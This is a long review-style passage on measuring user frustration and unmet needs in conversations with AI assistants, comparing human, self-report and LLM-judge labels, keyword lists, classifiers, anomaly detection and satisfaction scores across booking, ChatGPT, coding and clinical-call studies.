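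Li and colleagues found a similar gap in 729 social media posts by 123 people. Each writer labelled their own post by choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral", then six other people and five language models labelled the same post. Agreement (kappa) between the writers' labels and the majority label, whether from people or from models, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer reached a macro-F1 of 0.32, readers who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28, and the models reached 0.40. The models scored higher because they found half of the emotions the writers had chosen, while people found less than a third. Precision was about the same for both.

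One author introduced a pet dove with a smiley and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, which the wording hardly conveyed. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional. The low scores partly reflect a hard task, since a reader who chose joy when the author chose excitement was counted as wrong. The authors' labels are also an imperfect standard. Li and colleagues asked authors which emotions their posts expressed, which may differ from what the authors felt. They also suspected that some of these labels were spurious, but kept them because no outsider could check.

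Readers can agree with one another and still misjudge the writer. Labat and colleagues cite research by Troiano and colleagues in which people described events that had caused them a particular emotion. When readers judged how the writers had viewed those events, they agreed more with one another than with the writers. Saito and colleagues, who got their labels from ChatGPT users themselves, cite four earlier studies in which outsiders' labels often did not match what people actually felt.

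Readers sometimes disagree with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two people judging which dialogue would satisfy the user more agreed with a kappa of only 0.189, compared with 0.48 among the experts who labelled frustration in the appointment-booking study. People agreed more with the models (0.337) than with each other. Results like this may tempt researchers to replace human readers with several models and use the answer most of them choose.

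### Why models can agree and still be wrong

*Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025) applied this approach to 16,986 conversational turns from 261 undergraduates at three US institutions. The students were using PyTutor, a programming tutor that gives hints instead of full solutions. Versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude each gave every message up to five emotion labels and rated how pleasant the emotion was on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers averaged the ratings and kept the label that the most models gave.

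By this method, 45.8% of the students' messages were neutral, 22.2% showed confusion, 15.8% curiosity and 8.6% frustration. There were 736 frustrated messages, which implies a total of about 8,540, roughly half of the 16,986 turns in the conversations. The percentages therefore appear to cover only the students' messages, although the paper at one point describes all the turns as student turns.

According to the abstract, students "typically report mildly positive affect", but no student reported their feelings, and the median pleasantness rating was 5, the midpoint of the scale. The tie-breaking rules may also have lowered the frustration count. When equal numbers of models chose two labels, the researchers favoured higher pleasantness and then alphabetical order, so a tie between confusion and frustration would probably have gone to confusion. The researchers conclude that students' emotions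 were short-lived, but random labelling errors would make emotions seem to change more often than they did.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that without human labels they can't tell how well the models captured what students felt. Combining three models helps only if they make different mistakes. If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority will still be right only 80% of the time.

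High agreement can hide this problem. Suppose 20 of 100 users say they were frustrated when they sent their last message. Twenty-five of the 100 messages are curt, but only 10 of those came from frustrated users. If three models each flag every curt message and nothing else, kappa between any two models is 1, and a majority vote flags the same 25 messages. Kappa between each model and the users' own reports is only (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.29.

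Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found a less extreme version of this in transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two researchers labelled why a student had gone wrong at each of 100 moments, choosing a cause such as a calculation slip or a wrong mathematical idea, or "not applicable" if the transcript didn't contain enough evidence. The labels concern reasoning, not emotion, but labelling either requires inferring something the speaker hasn't stated. The researchers' initial agreement was a kappa of 0.588, and they settled their 29 disagreements by discussion, without seeing the models' answers.

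Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then labelled the same moments. Agreement between pairs of models (kappa) was 0.755 to 0.781, but their agreement with the researchers' final labels was only 0.524 to 0.597. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.568, no better than the best single model. A stronger Google model at maximum reasoning effort reached 0.594.

For every other type of case, the three models' most common mistake was to diagnose a wrong mathematical idea. They also rarely marked the evidence as too thin, each choosing "not applicable" for 9 or 10 of the 100 moments, compared with 21 for the researchers. In one case, a student worked through two divisions correctly before the recording became unclear. The researchers made no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a wrong mathematical idea. Part of the models' agreement may come from their shared instructions,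 which included 17 worked examples.

The models matched the final labels about as well as the two researchers had first matched each other, so this study doesn't show that a model is worse than a single human reader. However, agreement between the models turned out to be poor evidence that they were right, and the same caution applies when models judge frustration. If several models treat "never mind, I'll do it myself" as a sign of anger, they may agree only because they all tend to read short messages that way.

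### What clinicians agree on

Clinicians have agreed well when they worked from detailed criteria and trained together. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Language models played the users in 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it noticed the risk and whether it directed the user to human help.

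The six clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows for more than two raters. Outside clinicians might agree less, because all six worked for the company that developed the test and received feedback between rounds. An LLM judge with the same criteria reached 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view. The judge missed 15% to 23% of the responses that the majority considered potentially harmful, depending on the model used.

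These figures describe agreement about the chatbot. Bentley and colleagues also asked clinicians about the user, with less reassuring results. The researchers had instructed each simulated user to portray one of four levels of suicide risk, and clinicians picked the intended level in 71.6% of ratings. Of the 59 ratings that didn't match, 53 were too low. The instructions also set one of three levels for how openly the user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Clinicians picked the intended level 36.5% of the time, and random choice would have matched about a third of the time. The clinicians may have missed signs of risk, or the model playing the user may not have shown them. It's impossible to tell which from the transcript alone, and the same difficulty arises with a real user who hides suicidal thoughts.

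Doctors agreed much less in the validation of SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit of mental-health conversations. In SIM-VAIL, one language model plays a vulnerable user and another scores the chatbot's replies. To check those scores, 27 doctors made 488 ratings of how concerning a reply was, on a scale from 1 to 10. The correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same reply was 0.41, after adjustment for how harshly each doctor tended to rate. The intraclass correlation, which is also lower when raters use different parts of the scale, was 0.31.

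Several differences from VERA-MH could explain the lower agreement. The doctors received written instructions and examples but did not train together, and they saw a single user message and reply instead of a whole conversation. Most may not have been mental-health specialists. Ten of the 27 gave a specialty or role, and none of them was a psychiatrist.

The model's scores correlated with a doctor's ratings at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 correlation between two doctors. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings were at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. But comparison with a second doctor is a weak test when doctors' ratings are this noisy. Suppose each rating combines a judgement that all the doctors share with random personal variation. A judge that reproduced the shared judgement perfectly would then correlate with each doctor at √0.41,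 or about 0.64. By that standard, the model captured much of what the doctors agreed on, but not all of it. The ratings also concern the chatbot's reply, so they don't show whether doctors or models can recognise a user's distress.

### A labelling procedure

A team that wants to detect frustration with a document-editing assistant should first write down the exact question each label will answer. Only the user can directly answer "Was I frustrated at this moment?", but several readers can judge whether a message expresses frustration. If readers agree on whether the assistant handled an upset user well, that doesn't show that they can tell what the user felt. If the team can collect only a few hundred self-reports, it can use them to check labels from readers or models before relying on those labels for everyone else.

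The team must also decide whether to label messages, exchanges or whole conversations. In the data that Saito and colleagues used, people marked ChatGPT's replies as dissatisfying, and the researchers attached that label to the user's next message. Users who left right after a bad reply sent no next message, so a detector trained this way never learns from their departures. Labels for whole conversations include these users but don't show when the trouble began. A single message may be too little to judge distress from, since clinicians' labels for individual turns in *DistressBench* were unreliable.

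Labellers also need a rule about how much of the conversation to read. In the protocol from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' chats with AI, they start with the user's message and read the surrounding ones only if it is ambiguous. They may then read the assistant's next reply, because an apology can be a clue that the user was unhappy. This makes sense for finished conversations, but a live detector has to decide before the next reply exists. A team can still show labellers that reply to get better labels, though the detector may be unable to predict some of those labels.

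Labellers should be free to answer "cannot tell". In *Reading Between the Lines*, labellers give this answer if they can't decide within about three minutes. The team should report how often this happens and check how the detector classifies those conversations, because similar ones will occur in use. Leaving them out makes the task look easier than it is. Developers of tutoring detectors usually did this with cases that observers had marked with a question mark. LLM judges need the same option, and the team should compare how often models and people use it.

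To estimate how many frustrated users a detector misses, a team has to label a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 conversations and labellers find that 250 of those users were frustrated. Its precision is 50%, but its recall is still unknown. The team then labels a random 300 of the 9,500 unflagged conversations and finds 6 more frustrated users, or 2%. That suggests about 190 missed cases, for a recall of 250 / 440, or 57%. With only 6 cases in the sample, the true share of missed cases among unflagged conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which would put recall between 38% and 78%. A larger sample would narrow that range.

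Before training, the team should put each user's conversations entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, for the same reason that developers of tutoring detectors keep each student's data in one group. Saito and colleagues allowed messages from one dialogue to appear in both sets, and argued that this was safe because each example contained at most two of the user's messages. But when examples include the previous message, the same message can be the latest one in a training example and the previous one in a test example.

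## How well does text reveal frustration with an assistant?

So far, programs have varied widely in how much of the labelled frustration they find in text. Language models that read entire service dialogues came close to matching the labels that experts had settled on. Models that read single chat messages did only modestly better than chance at identifying which messages followed a disappointing reply. Models that read one-word spoken answers missed nearly all the frustrated answers.

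### Five ways to read the text

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues note that sentiment models often miss frustration when the user says nothing explicitly negative. In an extended version of one of their examples, a caller tells an automated booking system that she works and can come only after six. The system apologises and offers 2 p.m. She says "after six", the system apologises again and offers 3 p.m., and she repeats "after six".

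The cheapest method is to search each message for a list of insults, profanity and set phrases, which would find nothing in this call. Companies still use such lists. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code, leaked in March 2026 from Anthropic's programming assistant, that appeared to search users' prompts for swearing and for phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks". Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, said that this search costs almost nothing, while running a language model on every prompt would be expensive. In Kim's reading, the company only wanted to know whether frustration was rising or falling between releases. A list that misses most frustrated users can still show this trend if it misses about the same share each time.

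Sentiment and emotion classifiers are small language models trained on texts that people have labelled for tone or emotion. A sentiment classifier given only the words "after six" would probably detect no frustration. Given the whole call, it might react to the system's apologies.

Developers can also calculate features of the dialogue, much as tutoring researchers count errors and hint requests. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues used ten, including the number of turns and how similar each message was to the one before it. One measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, is the number of distinct words two messages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "After six" and "after six please" share two of three words, giving an index of 0.67. Another measure compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar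 numbers. This can match "after six" with "I work until the evening", even though they share no words. Logistic regression then turns the features into a prediction.

An LLM judge needs only instructions to classify frustration. The booking study's prompt lists signs of frustration, such as repeated requests, rejected suggestions and unfinished tasks, describes what is normal on a booking or reception line, and requires an answer of 1 or 0. The judge can receive the last message or the whole conversation, but only the whole conversation shows that a caller who says "after six" has said it before.

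Anomaly detection finds unusual messages instead of learning what dissatisfaction looks like. Saito and colleagues converted messages into embeddings and measured how isolated each one was. One of their methods, the local outlier factor, compares the density of messages around each message with the density around its nearest neighbours. The most successful version embedded each message together with the same user's previous one, so that an unusual change between the two could stand out. A user who switches from full sentences to one clipped word might get a high score, but a caller who keeps saying "after six" might not.

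The choice between a trained classifier and a prompted language model also depends on how many labels a team has and how fast the detector must work. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) reviews research on text classification in general. On average, trained classifiers needed about 100 labelled examples to match a prompted language model, but on yes-or-no tasks they could need thousands to beat one. A team can combine the two. In a study of what customers were asking chatbots for, Arora and colleagues sent only the classifier's uncertain cases to a language model. This came within about 2% of the language model's accuracy and halved the delay.

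### Booking and call-routing dialogues

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues compared four of these approaches on 555 conversations from a week of real use. In 270 of them, callers negotiated an appointment, and in 285 an automated receptionist tried to route the call. They chose these situations because callers were particularly prone to frustration in them. Their published figures imply that about a third of the conversations were frustrated. The table gives precision and recall for the frustrated conversations.

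| Method | Text it received | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | User's messages | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment classifier | Last message | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment classifier | Full conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Dialogue features | Full conversation | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Full conversation | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Full conversation | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
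| Llama 3.1, no examples | Full conversation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, two examples | Full conversation | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The keyword list caught only 1% of about 183 frustrated conversations, which is one or two, so its perfect precision means little. Its low recall is more informative, because it shows that callers rarely swore at the system even when it was failing them.

The sentiment classifier performed worse when it received full conversations. It flagged 89% of the calm ones, and its precision fell to about the base rate. The system's own apologies, such as "I'm sorry", could dominate the classifier's result, so a system that apologised whenever it couldn't find a slot would make its callers look unhappy. The dialogue features and the LLM judges were better at handling apologies and recognising repeated requests.

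Callers used only about three words per turn. LLM judges had macro-F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.75 when they received only the last message, and 0.83 to 0.87 when they received the full conversation. The difference suggests that much of the evidence lay in repetition and lack of progress, which a caller's final words may not show.

The judges have similar macro-F1 scores but would give different results in practice. At these rates, Llama with two examples would flag about 234 conversations, 176 of them from frustrated callers, and GPT-4o with two examples would flag about 131, 121 of them from frustrated callers. A company that chose Llama would find 55 more frustrated callers but also get 48 more false alarms.

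All the methods had trouble with long negotiations over appointment times. A caller who says "no" to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday may just be busy on those days, but the detectors often mistook such refusals for frustration. The LLM prompt may have encouraged this error by listing rejected suggestions as a sign of frustration, although it also described some back-and-forth as normal for bookings. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) relies on a similar cue, treating "don't", "no" and "not" as frequent signs that a programmer was dissatisfied with the previous answer. But "No, the other file" could be either a complaint or an answer to a question the assistant had just asked.

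The LLM judges also did poorly on conversations of up to three turns, which often contained too little context. This matters for live use, because a system has the best chance of recovering early in a conversation.

The best judge, Llama with two examples, matched the final labels more closely (an implied kappa of about 0.75) than the experts had first matched each other (0.48). One reason may be that the experts settled their disagreements before anyone scored the models, which would have made the final labels more consistent. The prompt also came from the same company as the labels and probably reflected the same idea of frustration, which may have raised agreement. The callers never said how they felt, so the scores show only that a model can reproduce the experts' judgement.

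The precision figures also depend on how common frustration was in these calls. Llama with two examples caught 96% of frustrated conversations and correctly left 84% of the others unflagged. If only 5% of conversations were frustrated, a judge with those same rates would be correct in about 24% of its flags, compared with 75% in these calls.

### Newer models and single chat messages

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were both released in 2024. The booking dialogues are internal company data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test with newer models, and more recent studies have used different tasks.

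Some of these studies measure whether the user objected, not how the user felt. *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers real sessions with programming agents, uses a language model to sort users' objections into types such as corrections, rejections and reports that the code failed. The model's instructions favour counting a message as an objection if it contains a phrase such as "you missed" or "never mind". *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tells its judge to consider what the agent had just done and not to decide "from the tone alone". Labellers can probably agree more easily on whether a user rejected a change than on whether the user was frustrated. But many people who reject a change are calm, so a count of objections can't be used as a count of frustrated users.

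Saito and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 against users' own judgements. Their English data contain 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT dialogues, and 147 of the messages followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. They had to drop another 50 dialogues because the user left straight after the dissatisfying reply. They tested each detector with four different inputs. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance is 17.8%.

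| Method | Assistant's reply only | User's message only | Reply and message | User's previous and current messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, trained on these data | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| Local outlier factor, OpenAI embeddings | 26.2% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 32.8% |

BERT-small, a compact language model, scored highest, but it did almost as well when given only the assistant's reply as when given only the user's reaction. The difference was well within the variation between test samples, and giving the model both texts didn't improve its score. It may have learned more about which replies tend to disappoint people than about how disappointed people write.

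GPT-5.1 did worse when given the assistant's reply as well as the user's message. In one dialogue, the assistant explained how to write a search function, and the user then sent a line of code that displays search results. GPT-5.1 correctly found no dissatisfaction when given only that message, but labelled the user dissatisfied when also given the assistant's reply. The researchers suggest that it mistook a change of topic for a sign that the reply had failed. The user had probably just moved on to the next part of the program, although dissatisfied users do sometimes change the subject. The prompt may have made such mistakes more likely by telling the model to flag anyone who might be dissatisfied, even if they didn't say so explicitly.

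GPT-5.1's scores aren't fully comparable with BERT-small's. BERT-small gave each message a probability, which let the researchers rank the messages, while the prompt asked GPT-5.1 only for a yes or a no. A yes-or-no detector can catch the cases it missed only by flagging every message, which lowers its precision to the base rate of 17.8%. If it caught half the dissatisfied messages with 34% precision, its area under the precision-recall curve would be about 0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 17.8%, or 26%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9%, so its flags could have been right about a third of the time.

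The local outlier factor improved most when it had the user's previous message, from 20.0% to 32.8%. To see why, Saito and colleagues examined dissatisfied messages that anomaly detection ranked as more unusual once it had this context. These averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for messages that ranked high with or without it, and their style differed more from the user's previous message. The method could still miss a user who complained by repeating a request. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then, after a reply the user marked as dissatisfying, for "5 more". The second request got a low anomaly score because it was so similar to the first.

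The previous message did not give the same advantage in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, although those samples contained only 6 to 26 dialogues each. An explicit correction doesn't always mean that the user is unhappy. In one Japanese dialogue, a user corrected the assistant about which television programme they meant but had not marked its reply as dissatisfying.

Another limitation is that the data was split by message, not by dialogue, which may explain some of BERT-small's lead over GPT-5.1. The average dialogue contributed nearly eight messages, so most dialogues probably appeared in both the training and the test data. One user wrote "That is even longer in terms of characters" and then "It's longer than the original". If the first message was in the training data and the second in the test data, BERT-small could benefit from having seen the same user make the same complaint, which wouldn't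 help it with a new user. GPT-5.1 wasn't trained on these messages, so the split can't have inflated its score in this way.

A larger study also found that users' own ratings were hard to predict. In the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, language models estimated how 90 people had rated 6,474 replies. The models received the conversation up to and including each reply, but not the user's next message, so they had to predict whether the reply would disappoint that person. Generic LLM judges had F1 scores of 0.17 to 0.30 at identifying dissatisfying replies. If 16% of the replies were dissatisfying, as in the full collection, flagging every reply would give an F1 score of about 0.28.

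A judge that also received a summary of the user's earlier ratings reached 0.37, which is still far from reliable. The summary described what made replies acceptable or disappointing to that user, who might, for example, prefer detailed steps to a short answer. The researchers also adjusted this judge's scores to fit how each user had rated earlier replies, which may account for part of the gain.

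### Short answers in clinical calls

Text is even less informative when people say little. *Does the Voice Matter?* examines follow-up calls that an automated agent from the company Ufonia made to eye patients. About 59% of patients' turns had only one or two words, compared with 13% in a standard collection of acted emotional speech. In two calls, patients answered similar questions with the words "Some of the time". Annotators who heard the recordings labelled one answer frustrated and the other not. A detector that reads only those four words cannot distinguish the two answers.

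Five language models read the transcripts of 714 turns from 30 calls, one turn at a time. Annotators had labelled 140 of the turns frustrated, including 39 that were one word long. Each model flagged only three or four of these 39, and all five flagged the same three. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, flagged three.

These misses don't seem to come from unreliable labels. In the six calls that three people labelled, the annotators could hear the patient, and they agreed unanimously on 75.0% of one-word turns and 78.8% of turns with eleven words or more.

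Earlier parts of the conversation didn't help much either. In the same six calls, giving the models up to six of the patient's previous turns improved accuracy by only about two percentage points. When the researchers added what the agent had just said, the models found between 3 and 5 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns, up from 2. More than half of those 21 turns came from a single call, so these counts might differ with other patients.

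The models tended to judge short answers as calm. When two Gemini 2.5 models both judged a turn's transcript "not frustrated" in all three attempts, the turn was frustrated 13.0% of the time. The share among all turns was 19.6%, so the unanimous judgment lowered the chance of frustration by only about a third. The researchers selected calls with signs of dissatisfaction and balanced the turns from six of them, so neither percentage describes ordinary calls. In the other 24 calls, where they kept every turn that the annotator could classify, 11.5% of turns were frustrated.

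Turn length also explained some of the models' success. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 67.4% from transcripts, compared with 50% for chance. A classifier given only the number of words in each turn reached 57.3%. A detector can therefore seem to detect frustration when it has partly learned that frustrated patients tend to say more.

Audio helped some models detect frustration, but it also led to false positives. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to pay attention to how the patient spoke, it found 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns. It also flagged 77 of the 278 one-word turns that were not frustrated, so only 23% of its flags on one-word turns were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash found only 4 of the 39 from the audio.

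The eight speech models in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* showed a similar weakness. When the wording was neutral and the synthetic voice mildly frustrated, they labelled at most 3.1% of clips as frustrated, while people who heard short excerpts classified the voice correctly 65.3% of the time. When the wording was frustrated and the voice neutral, the models labelled 40% to 75% of clips as frustrated, although they were prompted to judge only the voice.

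### Why the results differ so much

The booking, ChatGPT and clinical studies differ in almost every part of their design, so their scores don't rank the detectors.

| | Booking and routing calls | ChatGPT messages | Clinical calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | Company experts | The user | Annotators who heard the recording |
| Unit labelled | Whole dialogue | Message after a rated reply | One spoken turn |
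| Text the detector received | Last message or whole dialogue | One or two messages | Usually one turn |
| Base rate | About 33% | 17.8% | 50% in 6 calls, 11.5% in 24 |
| Main result | Macro-F1 up to 0.87 | Precision-recall area up to about 33% | 3 or 4 of 39 frustrated one-word turns found |

The difference in base rates explains only part of the gap between the first two studies' results. Llama's results with two examples correspond to a precision-recall area of about 73% on the booking dialogues. If frustration were as rare there as dissatisfaction was in the ChatGPT data, the same recall and specificity would give an area of about 55%. The best detector in the ChatGPT study reached about 33%, so something else must account for more than half of the gap.

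It matters whether a detector labels whole dialogues or single messages, because a whole dialogue offers several chances to find evidence. If a caller gives three neutral answers and then asks for a human, that one request can be enough to show that the dialogue went badly. A detector that labels each message must also classify the three neutral answers, and the caller may already have been annoyed when giving them.

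Extra context helped only when it contained the evidence behind the label. The booking experts judged whole dialogues, so repetition and lack of progress could influence both their labels and the model's predictions. In the clinical calls, some of the evidence was in the patient's voice, so adding earlier lines of the transcript couldn't provide it. The ChatGPT labels concerned the assistant's replies, so some of the users' next messages may contain no sign of dissatisfaction.

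The ChatGPT study is probably the closest guide for a general-purpose assistant, because it used typed messages and users' own judgements. Its sample was small and left out people who quit after a bad reply, so its results may not show how well a detector would work across all users.

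## How can a log show an unmet need when the user does not complain?

A man asked about his parking fine, got the procedure for the wrong city, typed "ok, thanks" and left. His messages contain no complaint for a detector to find. Developers can look at what users do after a reply, or have a language model judge whether the reply met the request. Both approaches involve guesswork, because the log seldom shows exactly what the user needed or what happened afterwards.

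### What users do instead of complaining

Each action in this table can be a sign of an unmet need, but each can also happen for unrelated reasons.

| The user | Possible unmet need | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The assistant misread it | The user has thought of a better question |
| Repeats the request | The reply didn't address it | The user wants another version, such as ten more slogans |
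| Corrects the assistant | The assistant made a mistake | The user is adding a detail they had left out |
| Narrows the task | The user has given up on the rest | The user prefers to work in stages |
| Accepts a poor answer | The user missed the fault or stopped trying | The answer is good enough for the purpose |
| Leaves | The user expects nothing better | The user got what they came for |

A signal is useful only if it is more common when a need is unmet. Suppose that 20 of every 100 users don't get what they need, and that 14 of these 20 leave without comment, as do 48 of the other 80. Then 14 of the 62 users who leave without comment had an unmet need. That is 23%, barely above the 20% among all users. Suppose also that 6 of the 20 correct the assistant, compared with 2 of the other 80. Then 6 of the 8 users who correct the assistant had an unmet need, but looking only for corrections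 would miss the other 14 users with unmet needs.

Repeated attempts are harder to interpret in chatbot logs than in tutoring software, which can identify wheel-spinning (repeated attempts without progress) because it has the right answers. An assistant usually has no answer key, so a fifth request for changes could mean that the assistant keeps failing or that the draft keeps improving. In the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues studied, users reworked the assistant's output far more often than they used it unchanged, so a detector that treated every revision as a failure would flag a lot of ordinary use.

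A user leaving the conversation is the hardest signal to interpret. Potts and Sudhof call a conversation a "walkaway" if it ends without meeting the user's goal and the user doesn't complain. Walkaways were the most common type of invisible failure in their ChatGPT data. But when two language models labeled walkaways from the transcripts alone, their labels matched only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16.

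Kappa rose to 0.81 when the models instead received a list of smaller signals, such as a repeated request or a reply that missed the user's intent. Three models had marked these signals beforehand. But both judges worked from the same list, so they could agree even where it was wrong.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log contains no reaction to the reply. Whether such a conversation counts as a failure depends entirely on how the model rates the reply. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, compared with 79% overall.

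Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The share of replies judged to be failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, although the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was one of the four models. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but no user saw the new replies, so nobody could have complained.

### Turning signals into a score

Satisfaction estimation combines such signals to predict how the user would rate the conversation. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPUR, a method developed at Microsoft. The researchers started with Bing Copilot conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each conversation, GPT-4 listed up to three ways the user had expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condensed these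 lists, in batches of 100 patterns, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.

To score a new conversation, GPT-4 identifies the signs present and rates each from 1 to 10 by how much it is likely to affect the user's satisfaction. Absent signs get 0. The final score is the sum of the satisfaction ratings minus the sum of the dissatisfaction ratings, and ranges from −100 to 100.

The parking-fine conversation might get 5 for gratitude, 4 for showing no frustration and 6 for accepting the assistant's suggestion, a total of +15. An irrelevant answer counts as a sign of dissatisfaction, but GPT-4 would have to detect that the procedure was for the wrong city. The prompt makes detection less likely because it restricts the assistant's replies to use as context for the user's messages.

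Some of the signs could mislead in other conversations too. SPUR's Copilot rubric counts a polite correction as satisfaction, and an abrupt change of topic or a sudden end to the conversation as dissatisfaction. These may be reasonable generalisations about people who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but the rubric includes no evidence from people who never rate anything.

With about 400 rated conversations for training, SPUR reached a weighted F1 of 75.4% on Copilot data, compared with 68.3% for GPT-4 without the rubric. Weighted F1 counts the more common class more heavily, so it doesn't show how many dissatisfied users SPUR found. *CAUSE*, a study of satisfaction estimation in task dialogues, reports that the usual test sets contain mostly satisfied users, so they are a poor test of whether a system detects dissatisfaction.

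SPUR also needs a new rubric for each kind of assistant. On three sets of task dialogues, rubrics learned from the same kind of dialogue improved the F1 score by 9% to 21% over the Copilot rubric. The rubric for booking dialogues included users settling for an option they hadn't wanted, which could reveal an unmet need without any complaint.

*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) retested SPUR on the same three collections with a neutral category added, and SPUR scored lower. SPUR had no neutral category, so the retest treated satisfaction scores close to zero as neutral. Researchers have still used the SPUR score to measure satisfaction, as in *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), which examines how users' and assistants' levels of expertise match.

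*TRACE*, which Amazon researchers described in August 2026, doesn't add up good and bad signs as SPUR does. Besides signs such as corrections and repetition, its language model looks for drift away from the original request and for failed tool calls. For each sign it finds, the model gives a confidence from 0 to 1. The software multiplies this by the sign's weight and keeps the highest result:

*c* = max(*weight* × *confidence*)

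If *c* is at least 0.7 or a tool call failed, the system passes the session to a second program that looks for the cause, such as an outdated document.

Suppose that an employee asks about the hotel allowance, gets last year's figure, asks again in different words and then types "never mind". The model might produce these numbers:

| Sign | Weight | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
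| Abandonment | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The highest result is 0.72, so the system flags the session. If she had typed "never mind" without asking again, the highest result would have been 0.475. Abandonment could reach only 0.5, even with complete confidence. The formula keeps only the strongest sign, so several weak ones don't add to the result.

*TRACE* is inconsistent about abandonment. Its description of the signals lists abandonment as an explicit sign with full weight, which would always flag the session, but the notes on the detector's prompt give it a weight of 0.5. The weight determines whether users who simply give up are ever flagged. The prompt's examples of abandonment are phrases such as "forget it", so a user who leaves without a word might not count in either version.

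The detector made no errors on 75 artificial conversations, 60 of which contained dissatisfaction. A simple prompt that asked whether the user was dissatisfied also made no errors, so the test was too easy to show whether the list of signs helps. Every sign of dissatisfaction in the test also had to have evidence in the text, so the test couldn't measure how well the detector identifies dissatisfied users who stay silent.

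### How much more do messages reveal than ratings?

Users' messages contain far more feedback than their ratings do. *Reading Between the Lines* measured the difference among 372 Google developers who used a programming assistant over nine weeks in 2025. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns. Gemini 1.5 Flash classified about 8% of turns as expressing positive or negative sentiment, and about seven in eight of those were negative. Lin and colleagues at Microsoft saw a similar pattern in Copilot, where users gave more of their positive feedback through thumbs and more of their negative feedback in messages.

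In the Google study, the model judged each message as a reaction to the assistant's previous reply. Pasted error messages often made developers seem unhappy, so a second prompt separated the developer's own words from the pasted text before the model judged the message again.

Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a positive or negative sentiment score. The two were significantly associated, but the sample was small, so the researchers labelled 50 turns in each sentiment category themselves. The model matched their labels 75% of the time overall: 85% for negative turns, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive.

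These figures suggest that the model was usually right when it labeled a turn negative, but it could still have missed many unhappy developers. It scored about 75% of all turns as neutral. If the researchers sampled turns by the model's label, about a quarter of these neutral scores were wrong, which is 19% of all turns. If only a third of those wrongly scored turns were really negative, the model would have missed about as many negative turns as it found.

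As in Saito and colleagues' study, the last reply before a user leaves without comment gets no score, because no user message follows it. About a third of conversations contained only one user message, so they got no score.

### Why friction is not frustration

Shao and colleagues used a much broader screen to find friction in Claude conversations. They asked a language model whether each conversation contained "a moment of friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment", including misunderstandings, clarification loops and failed attempts. For the 49.7% of conversations that the model flagged, they then asked about the cause, the user's response and the outcome.

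The assistant alone caused the friction in 38.6% of these conversations, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted. In 19.4% the user alone caused it, almost always by giving too little detail. In the remaining 42.0%, the user made a vague request, the assistant misread it, and the two problems made each other worse.

Users tried to recover in 78.7% of conversations with friction. The friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, learning or a better result, in 81.5% of cases where users challenged the assistant's reasoning and 76.8% of cases where they corrected a factual error. Rewording a request tended to work less well, and was unproductive in 40.4% of cases where the user had removed an image and tried again.

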